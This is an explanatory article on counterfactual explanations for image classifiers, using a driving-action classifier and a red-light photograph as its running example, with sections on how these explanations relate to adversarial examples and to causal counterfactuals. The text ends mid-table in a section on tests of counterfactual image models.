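# Counterfactual explanations for image classifiers and their use in reasoning about the safety of traffic scenes

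## What a counterfactual explanation of an image classifier is

A counterfactual explanation of an image classifier consists of an original image, called the query image, and a changed version of it, called the counterfactual image, which the classifier puts in a different class. Comparing the two shows a person what would have had to look different for the output to change. The class that the researcher wants the counterfactual image to receive is called the target class. Researchers have made such pairs for classifiers of faces, birds and road scenes. They are interested in road scenes because of safety, since a deep network that processes images from a car's camera produces its output without a reason that an engineer could check.

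An image classifier computes a score for each class on a fixed list from the pixel values of an image. The scores usually lie between 0 and 1, and when two classes compete, the classifier outputs the one with the higher score. *STEEX* (Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues) studies a driving-action classifier, a network that classifies a single photograph of the road by whether the car can move forward or has to stop. For one photograph, in which the traffic light is red and the car ahead has its brake lights on, the classifier outputs "stop".

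Their photographs measure 512 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so each one is a list of 393,216 numbers, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. The classifier divides this space into a region where "stop" scores higher and a region where "move forward" does. The decision boundary is the surface where the two scores are equal. Any counterfactual image for the red-light photograph lies on the other side of this boundary, but so do an enormous number of other images, nearly all of them useless as explanations.

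### The definition and its objective

The standard definition comes from work on decisions about people. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) uses the example of someone who is refused a bank loan and told that they would have received it with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. It defines an explanation as a statement of the values that certain variables had when the model returned its score, and of other values that would have changed the score if everything else had stayed the same. The ideal explanation changes as little as possible. It describes the "closest possible world" with the other outcome, a phrase taken from the philosophy of counterfactuals. The applicant does not need to know how the model works internally, because the explanation describes only how the output depends on facts outside the model.

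To find such an explanation, a computer searches for the input that makes a sum of two terms as small as possible. Write $x_q$ for the query image, $f$ for the classifier and $y'$ for the target class. The counterfactual image $x'$ is then

$$x' = \arg\min_{x}\; \ell\big(f(x),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, d(x_q, x).$$

The classification loss $\ell$ falls as the target class's score rises. Jacob and colleagues used the negative logarithm of that score, a common choice. The distance $d$ grows as the candidate image becomes less like the query image, and the weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly that distance counts against a gain in score. Wachter and colleagues instead weighted the other term, the squared gap between output and target, and raised the weight step by step until the output was close enough to the target. Dividing their sum by that weight gives the form above without changing which image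 minimizes it, so a large weight in their version corresponds to a small $\lambda$ here.

Some invented numbers for the red-light photograph make the trade-off visible. Suppose the search had only three candidates to choose from.

| Candidate image | Score for "move forward" | Loss | Distance | Sum at λ = 0.1 | Sum at λ = 0.5 | Sum at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query image, unchanged | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
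| Light turned green | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.61 | 1.01 | 3.51 |
| Light green, brake lights off | 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.30 | 1.30 | 7.55 |

At $\lambda = 3$, the unchanged photograph has the lowest sum, so the output never flips. At 0.5, the picture with only the light changed has the lowest sum. At 0.1, the brake lights go off as well, although the flip did not need it, because the loss keeps falling after the image crosses the boundary. So the formula does not guarantee the smallest change that would flip the output. It finds a minimum of the sum, which depends on the $\lambda$ the researcher picked.

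The real photograph gave a similar result. When Jacob and colleagues let their search change anything in the image, it turned the traffic light green and the brake lights off, which left open whether both changes were necessary. When they confined the search to the traffic light, changing the light alone switched the output to "move forward", even though a stopped car was still in the way.

They also tested what the distance term contributes by setting $\lambda$ to zero in an experiment on face portraits. With the term, a face-recognition network still matched the person in 97.6% of the counterfactual images for a "smile" classifier and 96.0% for a "young" classifier. Without it, the shares fell to 65.2% and 37.0%, because the search often flipped the classifier's output by producing a different person.

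The choice of distance matters as much as its weight. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, admission-test score and earlier grade average, then asked what changes to these inputs would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distance, and with the race variable held to a permitted value, the nearest counterfactual gave one student an earlier grade average of 8.4 and another −1.6, although the students' real averages lay between 2.4 and 3.7. Rescaling each variable by how much it normally varies brought the results back into range. Images have no such easy fix, because all 393,216 pixel values can stay within their permitted range while the picture as a whole is not one a camera could have taken.

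### Where and what

Most earlier explanations of single outputs were saliency maps, which are heat maps laid over the image to mark the pixels with the most influence on the output. For the red-light photograph, a good map would highlight the area around the traffic light and perhaps around the car ahead. An engineer could not tell from the map whether the light's colour, its shape or its presence mattered. The counterfactual image shows that the colour mattered, because it changes the light to green. Concept attribution, which links an output to named concepts instead of pixels, leaves a similar gap. *FiRe* (2026) says that both older methods identify what goes with a prediction, while a counterfactual image shows what would need to change.

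A counterfactual explanation is always relative to an alternative class, so changing the target class can bring out a different feature of the same photograph. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019) took a photograph that a classifier labelled as a crested auklet and asked why it was not labelled as a red-faced cormorant. A saliency map might mark the crown, the neck and the beak, but the two species share many of these features. Their method selected the beak because swapping that region with one from a photograph of a cormorant would push the classifier towards "cormorant".

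Saliency maps have other weaknesses. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023) cite evidence in *OCTET* that some of them merely trace the edges in a picture, regardless of the model they are supposed to explain. In a user study, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), the maps helped participants notice the highlighted features, but participants still found it very hard to apply that knowledge to new images, which showed the same features at other angles and sizes. Counterfactual images share this last difficulty, because each of them also concerns a single photograph. A counterfactual image also shows only one route across the classifier's decision boundary, whereas a saliency map grades every region of the picture at once.

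### Minimal and meaningful

Jacob and colleagues ask that the changes be minimal and meaningful. Changes are minimal if the new image stays as similar as possible to the query image, measured by some distance or by how few things differ, and meaningful if a person can interpret them. Zemni and colleagues explain why both are needed. A change can be minimal and tell the viewer nothing, as in an adversarial example, where the image changes so slightly that people see no relevant difference although the classifier's output flips. A change that is meaningful but larger than necessary makes it hard to pick out the decisive detail.

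The two demands conflict because the smallest change that crosses the boundary usually produces an unrealistic image. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) illustrate this in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* with two paths from one data point. The shorter path crosses the boundary where there are no real data, while the longer one stays near real data. At a junction with two signals for the same lane, turning only one green is the smaller edit, but the two signals would never differ at a working junction. Wachter and colleagues had already written that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as to be close, and that more research was needed before counterfactuals could reliably explain the classification of images.

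Realism can also conflict with minimality. In ordinary traffic, a green light and released brakes usually go together, so a method that keeps its images typical tends to change both, even when changing one would have flipped the output. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, consider it a merit of their method that it respects such correlations. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) instead recommends that each counterfactual image change a single concept if possible. Both aims are sensible, but they lead to different images for the red-light photograph.

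Most current methods handle the conflict by restricting the search to images that a generator can produce. A generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, the latent code, into an image. After training on many road photographs, it tends to turn codes into pictures that look like road photographs. The search then adjusts the code $z$ instead of the pixels:

$$z' = \arg\min_{z}\; \ell\big(f(G(z)),\, y'\big) + \lambda\, d(z_q, z),$$

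where $G$ is the generator and $z_q$ is the code that best reproduces the query image. A small step in the code can repaint a whole traffic light, while a small step in pixel space mostly adds faint noise. The method first has to find $z_q$, and the reproduction is never exact. Zemni and colleagues therefore require that the classifier give the reproduced image the same output as the original before the search begins.

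A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. To edit an existing photograph, a typical method adds some noise to it and then steers the removal towards the target class. Oueslati and colleagues describe diffusion models as the current standard for realistic edits, though newer designs are appearing. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to transform the query image directly towards the target class, and reports needing much less computation than earlier generators.

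In all of these methods, the explanation depends partly on the generator. The generator that Jacob and colleagues used keeps every object in its place, so their counterfactual images can show that the colour of a light affects the classifier's decision but cannot show that the position of a car does. This raises the question of faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what the classifier uses or what the generator or the viewer supplies.

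### Three claims from one image

Someone who compares the red-light photograph with its green-light version may conclude that changing the light's colour flips the classifier's output for this photograph. They may also conclude that the colour of traffic lights affects the classifier's output in general, or even that a car using this classifier would start driving towards a stationary vehicle as soon as the light turned green. The two pictures support these three conclusions to very different degrees.

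Anyone with access to the classifier can run it on the new image to check that the change flips the output. Jacob and colleagues got the target class in more than 99.5% of their attempts for each of five classifiers. Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues (2024), in *GIFT*, call counterfactual explanations faithful because the method works on the classifier itself and not on a simplified stand-in. This is correct, but the flip results from the whole difference between the two images, and imperfect reproduction can slightly alter regions the method was not meant to change. To attribute the flip to the light, one has to show that these unintended differences would not have caused it.

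A conclusion about traffic lights in general is a global explanation, which covers the model's behaviour across many inputs. A single counterfactual image is a local explanation, which covers one input, and it is often consistent with several global explanations. Zablocki and colleagues give the example of a red metal ball that turns brown as the output flips. The classifier might respond to red objects, only to red metal objects, or to the presence of something brown. To choose between these explanations, their method drafts candidate rules from many counterfactual pairs, then tests them by adding or removing the suspected feature in further images and counting how often the output changes. In their illustration, with a classifier that detects red metal objects, removing red objects changed the output, but inserting red objects of another material did not.

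*Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) reports single directions in a generator's latent space that produce counterfactual images for an entire data set. However, Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual can leave a variable unchanged even if that variable matters to the classifier. The classifier may therefore still use brake lights even though a green light was enough to flip its output for one photograph. Jacob and colleagues found other photographs in which changing the car ahead flipped the output. They also found some in which a green or red gleam on a building was enough, which is undesirable.

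The conclusion about the road goes furthest beyond what the pictures show. The classifier learned from BDD-OIA, a set of driving photographs labelled with the actions that each scene allows. According to *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which introduced the set, these are complex scenes in which several actions are often possible, and Zemni and colleagues note that "stop" and "move forward" can both apply to the same photograph. An output of "move forward" is therefore a label for one still image, several steps short of a command to a motor. Zablocki and colleagues also concede that changing an image is not equivalent to changing the physical scene before the camera recorded it. Jacob and colleagues present their green light in front of a stopped car only as a way to identify potentially safety-critical problems. Suspecting such a problem is a good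 reason to run a test on a track or in a simulator.

Counterfactual explanations of newer driving models are closer to behaviour on the road in one respect, since these models output a planned path together with a written reason for it. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes from the image the object that the model's text gave as the reason, runs the model again, and measures how far the planned path moves, relative to how far it moves when the camera image is blank. Because there is no class to flip, the result is a matter of degree, and the written reason can change while the path stays the same. The output is still a plan computed from an edited image, so evidence about behaviour has to come from vehicles and the people in them. *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* (Zewe,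 2026) describes work of this kind, in which explanations in terms of familiar concepts helped drivers predict what an autonomous vehicle would do in surprising situations.

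## Mathematical analysis: small pixel changes and adversarial examples

Turning the traffic light green in the red-light photograph flips the classifier's output, but a much smaller change usually would too. An unrestricted search over all 393,216 pixel values tends to leave the light red and spread a faint pattern across the whole picture. The result looks identical to the original to a person, yet the classifier outputs "move forward". Oueslati and colleagues describe this as the search collapsing into an adversarial attack. The new image meets the objective because it flips the output and stays close to the query image, but it changes nothing a person could name. The arithmetic is simplest for a linear classifier.

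### The smallest flip of a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies every pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the products. For an image $x$ with $n$ values, its score is

$$s(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b = w\cdot x + b,$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Say that the classifier outputs "move forward" when the score is above zero and "stop" when it is below, and that the query image scores $-r$. Adding a change $\delta$ to the image raises the score by $w\cdot\delta$, so the image reaches the decision boundary when $w\cdot\delta = r$.

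Many changes satisfy that equation. The search wants the one with the smallest Euclidean length $\|\delta\|_2$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $w\cdot\delta$ never exceeds $\|w\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2$, and it reaches that limit only when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $w$. The smallest change is therefore

$$\delta^* = \frac{r}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad \|\delta^*\|_2 = \frac{r}{\|w\|_2},$$

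and any slightly longer step in that direction flips the output. The pattern $\delta^*$ is a scaled copy of the weights. It has the same shape for a busy junction as for an empty motorway, so it cannot depict anything specific to the scene.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) solved the objective of Wachter and colleagues for this case in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. With squared Euclidean distance, the solution is $\delta = r\,w/(\|w\|_2^2+\lambda)$. This change has the same direction as $\delta^*$ but stops a little short of the boundary. DeepFool, an algorithm for attacking classifiers, takes the step $\delta^*$. As $\lambda$ shrinks to zero, $\delta$ approaches $\delta^*$, so the explanation method and the attack return the same image in the limit.

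### What the distance does to the picture

Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the score has to rise by 20. If every value moves by the same amount $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by $393{,}216 \times 0.01 \times \varepsilon$, so an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.0051 is enough. An ordinary digital image has 255 brightness steps from black to full intensity, so one step is about 0.0039 and each value moves by about 1.3 steps.

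The search could instead change as few values as possible. Changing a value from 0 to 1, or from 1 to 0, adds at most 0.01 to the score, so 2,000 values have to change completely. Both calculations assume that the values have room to move in the required direction.

| Change to the image | Values changed | Largest single change | Euclidean distance | Sum of absolute changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
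| Every value, slightly | 393,216 | 0.0051 | 3.2 | 2,000 |
| A few values, completely | 2,000 | 1 | 44.7 | 2,000 |

The faint change is 14 times smaller than the speckled one in Euclidean distance, but almost 200 times larger in the number of values changed. The two are equal under the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended, a rescaled sum of absolute changes, which they chose because it tends to alter few variables. If some weights were larger than others, minimizing this distance would select the pixels with the largest weights.

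Neither picture explains much. Placed together, the 2,000 values would fill a patch of about 26 by 26 pixels, perhaps enough to repaint a traffic light. But if the weights are equal in size, changing 2,000 values scattered over the sky and the road has the same effect, and no term in the objective favours those in the light.

If each value instead moved up or down by 0.0051 at random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the score would typically shift by about 0.03 rather than 20. Random camera noise is therefore very unlikely to cause this flip, but a search with access to the weights immediately finds a change that does.

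### From linear classifiers to deep networks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used this calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) to explain why neural networks are so easy to fool. A deep network is not linear across all images, but a linear function approximates it near any one image. In this approximation, the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each pixel value, takes the place of the weights. The researchers moved every value of a photograph by the equivalent of one brightness level, up or down according to the sign of the gradient, and a well-known image network changed its answer.

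"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also describes a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing every pixel value by 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%, although people could still read the digits. The pattern of changes came from the signs of the classifier's weights, and a person looking at it would not guess that it had anything to do with 3s and 7s. So the smallest change that flips a classification can be impossible for a person to interpret, even when the classifier is accurate and simple enough to write down in full.

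Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to the number of pixels, since many tiny changes add up. In the example above, a 64 by 32 version of the photograph with the same weights would need a change of 83 brightness levels per value, which anyone would notice. *A New Angle on L2 Regularization* (2018) argues instead that adversarial examples exist when the decision boundary lies close to the real images, however many pixels those have. The formula $r/\|w\|_2$ is compatible with this objection, because a classifier trained on larger images might have smaller weights.

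Experiments on real networks support a link between resolution and vulnerability to small pixel changes, but they don't establish its cause. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trained 192 networks on pictures of seeds, food and AI-generated scenes, using the same pictures at four resolutions. As resolution rose, the mean squared change needed to fool the networks fell. Typical values were between $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$, a range that includes the worked example's change of $2.6\times10^{-5}$. This measure is an average over all pixel values, so it reflects how faint the change is rather than its total size. Causing one particular wrong classification required little more change than causing any wrong classification. This matters for counterfactual explanations, which often aim for one particular class.

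### "A counterfactual by a different name"

When they proposed counterfactual explanations, Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". But they saw two differences. Attacks usually change many variables slightly, while a readable explanation would change only a few, and the attacked images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images.

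Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both. Against the first, they cite experiments in which, for most images, changing a single pixel was enough to make a network output at least one wrong class. The 2,000 specks on the red-light photograph are also a sparse change that tells the viewer nothing. Against the second, they note that adversarial images can still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a cheap camera. A road camera could record such a picture, so it is hard to call it impossible.

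A distance that matches human perception may not help either. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so such a distance would also rate them as very close. On the red-light photograph, it would be near zero for the faint pattern and clearly larger for the green light, so the search would still return the pattern.

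Browne and Swift accept that the two methods are formally the same but argue that they differ in semantics, that is, in whether the variables stand for something the recipient of the explanation understands. Income is such a variable, unlike the redness of one pixel. If the driving-action classifier took a short list such as "light: red, brake lights: on" as input, the same search would return "light: green", which everyone would accept as an explanation. Browne and Swift suggest looking for such variables inside the network, for instance a unit that reliably responds to hubcaps, though they concede that researchers have found clear meanings for only some units.

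Experiments by Pawelczyk and colleagues support the formal half of this position. They used records of income and criminal history, in which every variable has a name, rather than images. They compared the changes that explanation methods and adversarial attacks made to the same records. When the explanation method and the attack were of the same type, their rankings of which variables to change had average correlations between 0.90 and 1.00.

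Freiesleben objects that a change can be meaningful and still be an attack. For example, a loan applicant who gets approved by claiming two more pets than she owns has changed a variable that anyone understands. Similarly, Jacob and colleagues found that a coloured gleam on a building in a road image could flip the classifier's output. A person can easily name that change, but it should not matter to a driver. Semantics explains why people can understand some edits and not others, but it does not determine whether the classifier was right to respond to them.

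Freiesleben therefore separates the two by the true label, the output that a competent person would give. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, while a counterfactual may or may not be. To show that the concepts differ, Freiesleben imagines a classifier that is always right. It still has counterfactuals, such as a 9 that resembles a given 3, but no adversarial examples, because no image can fool it. The second, lesser difference concerns proximity. With $f$ now standing for the class that the classifier outputs, the definitions are:

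- A counterfactual to $x$ is an image $c$ with $f(c)\neq f(x)$ at the smallest possible distance from $x$.
- An adversarial example to $x$ is an image $a$ within some chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, with $f(a)\neq f(x)$ and $f(a)$ different from the true label of $a$.

*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) describes the first difference for linear classifiers. If the true labels also follow a linear rule, adversarial examples exist when the image lies farther from the true boundary than from the classifier's boundary. The red-light photograph fits this description because changing the right answer requires at least repainting the light, while changing the classifier's answer may only require changing each pixel value by one brightness level.

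The true label settles whether some edited versions of that photograph are adversarial. With the faint pattern added, the light is still red, so "move forward" is wrong and the image is adversarial. If an edit turns the light green and removes the car ahead, "move forward" is right and the image is not adversarial. The difficult version has a green light and a stopped car. If the correct answer is "stop", this image can be both an adversarial example and the most useful explanation of the three, because it exposes a possible hazard. Whether "move forward" counts as wrong here depends on how the people who labelled the data treated such scenes. Freiesleben acknowledges that true labels are often expensive or unknown.

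Measured in pixels, the faint pattern is closer to the original image than any edit that turns the light green, so the proximity condition makes the pattern the counterfactual and rules out the edit that people would want to see. The condition has a good purpose, to exclude unnecessary changes such as the brake lights going off, but it achieves this only if the distance measure already ranks edits by relevance.

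Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues observe that the choice of definition hardly matters for tiny pixel changes, because the true label stays the same. It starts to matter when edits are large enough to change the true label, which are the edits that counterfactual methods for road scenes try to make.

### Searching only among realistic images

The more common remedy is to search among the images that a generator can produce. Its effect on a linear classifier is easy to write down. Near the code $z_q$ of the query image, a small change $u$ to the code changes the image by $Ju$, where the matrix $J$ records how each pixel value responds to each number in the code. The score then changes by

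$$w\cdot(Ju) = (J^{\top}w)\cdot u.$$

Only the part of $w$ that lies along directions the generator can produce has any effect. If no change to the code can produce the faint pattern, the search will never find it, however strongly the classifier responds to it.

This can make a classifier look more robust than it is. In the worked example, the shortest flip had a Euclidean length of 3.2. If the generator's directions capture 1% of the squared length of $w$, the shortest flip within its range is 32, ten times longer. When a search has to repaint a whole traffic light before the output flips, this does not show that the classifier withstands smaller changes, because the generator could not make the ones that would have worked.

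The remedy assumes that the generator can produce every change that matters on the road, and only changes that people can see. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) found that the second assumption can fail. When they trained a generator to make counterfactual images and penalized it for differing from the original pixels, it began adding imperceptible noise that flipped the classifier's output. They replaced the penalty with one that ties distances between images to distances between the classifier's internal features. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that one generator-based explanation method and one generator-based attack have the same objective if they use the same generator and are allowed to change every variable.

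A method that removes faint pixel patterns from its counterfactuals can hide real weaknesses if the classifier relies on those patterns. Freiesleben, following earlier research, thinks that adversarial examples arise partly because classifiers learn patterns that predict the label well but that people do not use. If so, a faint pattern that changes the classifier's output for a photograph of a red light may be part of what the classifier learned. For example, a classifier might respond both to the colour of lights and to a texture left by one camera's image compression. A generator that smooths away the texture would still produce convincing pictures of the lights changing colour. An engineer could approve the classifier based on these pictures, then see its outputs shift when the manufacturer fits a different camera.

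*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) describes a method that uses no generator and edits only the parts of the image that a causal analysis of the classifier marks as relevant. In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) use a generator as a filter, passing each candidate through a diffusion model that removes faint noise before the classifier scores it. This does not change the classifier's weights, but the method misses any weakness to the noise that the filter removes. To find label flips caused by such noise as well as those caused by realistic changes, an engineer would have to run an unconstrained pixel search alongside the realistic one.

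### Training the classifier to resist small changes

The other remedy is to change the classifier through adversarial training, which adds images with worst-case perturbations to the training set, each with its correct label. For a linear classifier, the worst change of at most $\varepsilon$ per value lowers the correct class's score by $\varepsilon(|w_1|+\dots+|w_n|)$. Training on these images therefore pushes down the sum of absolute weights, which was large enough for a faint pattern to flip the classification. In the worked example, that sum is 3,932. It would have to fall to 200 before a flip required a change of 0.1 per value, or about 25 brightness levels.

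Goodfellow and colleagues tried adversarial training on a network that reads handwritten digits. Its error rate on adversarial images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its weights became more localized and easier to interpret. Its average confidence on the adversarial images it misclassified was still 81.4%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks, like ordinary ones, could be fooled with less change per pixel as image resolution rose. Jeanneret and colleagues cite evidence that attacks on adversarially trained networks produce visibly meaningful changes, which can be used as explanations, but that the training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

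Using the retrained network to explain the original one assumes that both rely on the same features, although the purpose of retraining was to stop the network from relying on some of them. Freiesleben similarly notes that an attack developed on a stand-in model succeeds if it also fools the real system, but an explanation has to be faithful to the model it explains. If the car runs the retrained network, this problem disappears but the loss of accuracy remains. If the car still runs the original, each counterfactual image from the retrained network is a hypothesis that an engineer can check by running the original on the same image. If the edit also changes the original's classification, it is sufficient for that network too, though a much smaller change might also have been enough.

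## Causal analysis: changing an image and changing the scene it shows

An engineer who wants to know how rain affects a driving-action classifier could paint water droplets onto a dry photograph and run the classifier again. In a real shower the road would be wet too, and the classifier might respond to that instead. Three operations are easy to confuse here:

- A pixel edit changes the numbers that go into the classifier, for example by painting droplets on the image, and leaves the rest of the picture alone.
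- An intervention on the scene sets one feature, such as the weather, and lets everything that depends on it change as well. It describes what happens in general, across many streets.
- A causal counterfactual concerns one scene that a camera has already recorded, and describes what this street would have looked like at that moment if it had been raining.

Papers on medical images often apply the word "counterfactual" to any edit that keeps the picture recognizable. To avoid confusion, *To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) uses "causal counterfactual" only for changes that follow from a causal model. A causal counterfactual doesn't have to change a classifier's output. For example, the classifier may give the same output for a street in the rain as for the original dry street.

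### Structural causal models and the rain example

A structural causal model is a set of equations, called mechanisms, that each compute one variable from its direct causes and from unobserved factors. The equations only work in one direction, from cause to effect. For example, rain makes a road wet, but hosing down the road does not make it rain. A causal graph shows the same dependencies as arrows from causes to effects.

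In an invented example, $R$ stands for rain, $W$ for a wet road, $D$ for droplets on the lens, and $S$ for a street-cleaning truck that has just passed. Each is 1 if present and 0 if not. The road is wet if it rains or the truck has passed, and droplets appear exactly when it rains, so $D = R$. A classifier computes the brake score $3W + D - 2$ and outputs "brake" when the score is positive.

| Image | Wet road | Droplets | Score | Output |
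|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry street | 0 | 0 | −2 | do not brake |
| Droplets painted on | 0 | 1 | −1 | do not brake |
| Wet road painted on | 1 | 0 | +1 | brake |
| Real rain | 1 | 1 | +2 | brake |

Painting on the droplets does not change this classifier's output, whether the road is wet or dry. An engineer who treated the droplets as a stand-in for rain would wrongly conclude that the classifier is unaffected by rain, when it would brake in every shower. Droplets are only one effect of rain, so editing them alone does not show how the classifier responds to rain.

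The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out three steps for computing a causal counterfactual. Here they are for the dry photograph:

1. Infer the unobserved factors (abduction). It is not raining and the road is dry, so no truck has passed and $S = 0$.
2. Set the feature (action). Put $R = 1$, overriding whatever normally determines the weather.
3. Recompute what depends on it (prediction). Now $W = 1$ and $D = 1$, the score is +2, and the classifier outputs "brake".

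The inference in step 1 distinguishes a causal counterfactual from an intervention in general. Suppose that the truck has just passed in 10% of scenes, whatever the weather. If the weather were dry everywhere, 10% of roads would be wet. But if a photograph taken in the rain shows the truck, that road would have been wet even in dry weather, and the classifier would still have output "brake" with a score of +1. If the truck could have passed without appearing in the picture, the photograph does not reveal whether it did, because the rain would have wetted the road either way. Step 1 then gives a 10% probability that the truck passed, instead of a single value.

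### What an edit shows about the classifier and about the world

Painting droplets on an image is also an intervention, but on the classifier's input. The output depends only on the pixels, so no hidden factor can account for a difference between the two runs. The score of −1 is therefore a fact about the classifier, even if no camera ever records droplets above a dry road. Running the classifier does not show how often such a picture would occur in the world or what else would change along with the droplets.

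Ibrahim and colleagues compare three ways of choosing what else should change in an edited image. A generator can hold all other features fixed, follow the correlations in its training data, or follow a causal graph. In the rain example, adding only droplets gives a score of −1. Droplets and wet roads usually occur together, so a generator that follows correlations would also wet the road, raising the score to +2. A viewer who had asked only for droplets would then attribute the flip to them. Oueslati and colleagues count respecting correlations as a merit of their method, but it carries this risk. A generator with the right causal graph wets the road when asked for rain but not when asked for droplets.

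Ibrahim and colleagues measured this problem in chest X-rays. They assumed that age affects the risk of fluid around the lungs, so adding or removing the fluid should not change the patient's apparent age. The apparent age was off by an average of 9.7 years with the generator that followed correlations, 3.5 years when the other features stayed fixed, and 3.8 years with the causal graph.

However, the causal version's performance depends on its graph. On coloured handwritten digits, for which the researchers had written the true equations, it was always the best of the three or not significantly worse than the best. When they reversed the arrows of one graph, it did about as badly as the worse of its two competitors in each test.

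### Necessity, sufficiency and actual causes

In the red-light photograph, changing only the light from red to green changed the output from "stop" to "move forward". The red light was therefore necessary for the output "stop" in that photograph. To test whether it was also sufficient, one would have to remove the other possible reasons for stopping and leave the light red.

Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, define sufficient and necessary explanations for a simulated car that crashes on a track full of obstacles. A sufficient explanation is a set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are removed. A necessary explanation is a set whose removal prevents the crash. Both sets must be minimal, meaning that they include no unneeded obstacles. In their example, obstacles 3, 5 and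 6 reproduce the crash, but so do 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 therefore doesn't prevent the crash, because 1, 5 and 6 still cause it. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although those two obstacles alone would not have caused it.

A classifier's output can have more than one sufficient cause. Suppose an image shows a red light and a stopped car, and either is enough for the classifier to output "stop". Turning the light green would leave the output unchanged, and so would removing the car. An engineer who edited one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

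The formal framework behind this work is actual causality, which the computer scientist Joseph Halpern developed with Pearl and later revised. In plain terms, Halpern's revised definition says that a fact is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

- The fact and the outcome both occurred.
- If the fact had been different, the outcome would not have occurred, possibly with some other variables held at the values they actually had.
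- No smaller part of the fact meets the second condition by itself.

Holding variables fixed matters when something else would have produced the same output. Suppose that the street-cleaning truck goes out only on dry days. It rains, the road is wet, and the classifier outputs "brake". Without the rain, the truck would have come and wet the road anyway, and the output would have been the same. The rain therefore fails the simple test for a cause, which is whether the output would have differed without it. Halpern's definition lets us hold the truck at its actual value, absent. Without rain the score is then −2, so the rain was an actual cause. The droplets were not, because removing them leaves a score of +1.

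### Generators with causal equations

The first step of Pearl's procedure is the difficult one for images, because the unobserved factors behind a photograph include everything the labels leave out, such as the exact shape of each object. In *Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference*, Pawlowski, Castro and Glocker (2020) used neural networks as the mechanisms and trained them to recover these factors from an image as well.

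They tested the idea on handwritten digits whose brightness depended on stroke thickness. With thickness $t$ and an unobserved factor $\epsilon$, the brightness was

$$i = 64 + 191\,\sigma(2t - 5 + 0.5\,\epsilon), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

A digit with a thickness of 2.5 and a brightness of 159.5 must have $\epsilon = 0$. If its thickness had been 4.5, its brightness would have been about 252. An edit that only thickened the strokes would leave the brightness at 159.5.

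The researchers had written the equations, so they could compute the true counterfactual images and compare three models' outputs with them. They used each model to increase the stroke thickness by 2. A model that treated the image as independent of thickness and brightness changed nothing, and its average error per pixel was 41.6. A model that could draw strokes of a given thickness and brightness, but did not connect the two, made the strokes thicker but not brighter, and its error was 31.8. The full causal model had an error of 17.6.

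Pawlowski and colleagues also trained a causal model on brain scans, where there are no true counterfactuals to compare with the model's output. They suggest that a second scan of the same person a few years later could approximate the counterfactual for a change in age. Their method requires every variable to be observed and assumes that no hidden factor influences more than one of them.

### Three tests that need no true counterfactual

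*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) derives three tests from properties that hold in every structural causal model. Let $f(x, p, p')$ be the image a model produces from an image $x$ with features $p$ when the requested features are $p'$.

- Composition: requesting the features that the image already has should change nothing, so $f(x,p,p)=x$.
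- Effectiveness: the new image should have the requested features. A separate classifier usually judges this.
- Reversibility: changing a feature and then changing it back should restore the original, so $f(f(x,p,p'),p',p)=x$. This holds only if the features and the unobserved factors can be recovered exactly from the image.

The tests used coloured handwritten digits. The table gives results for requests to change the digit. Distances are pixel differences from the original image, and lower is better. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it from that code. A GAN is a generator trained to produce images that a second network classifies as real.

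| Model | Composition distance | Requested digit shown | Reversibility distance |
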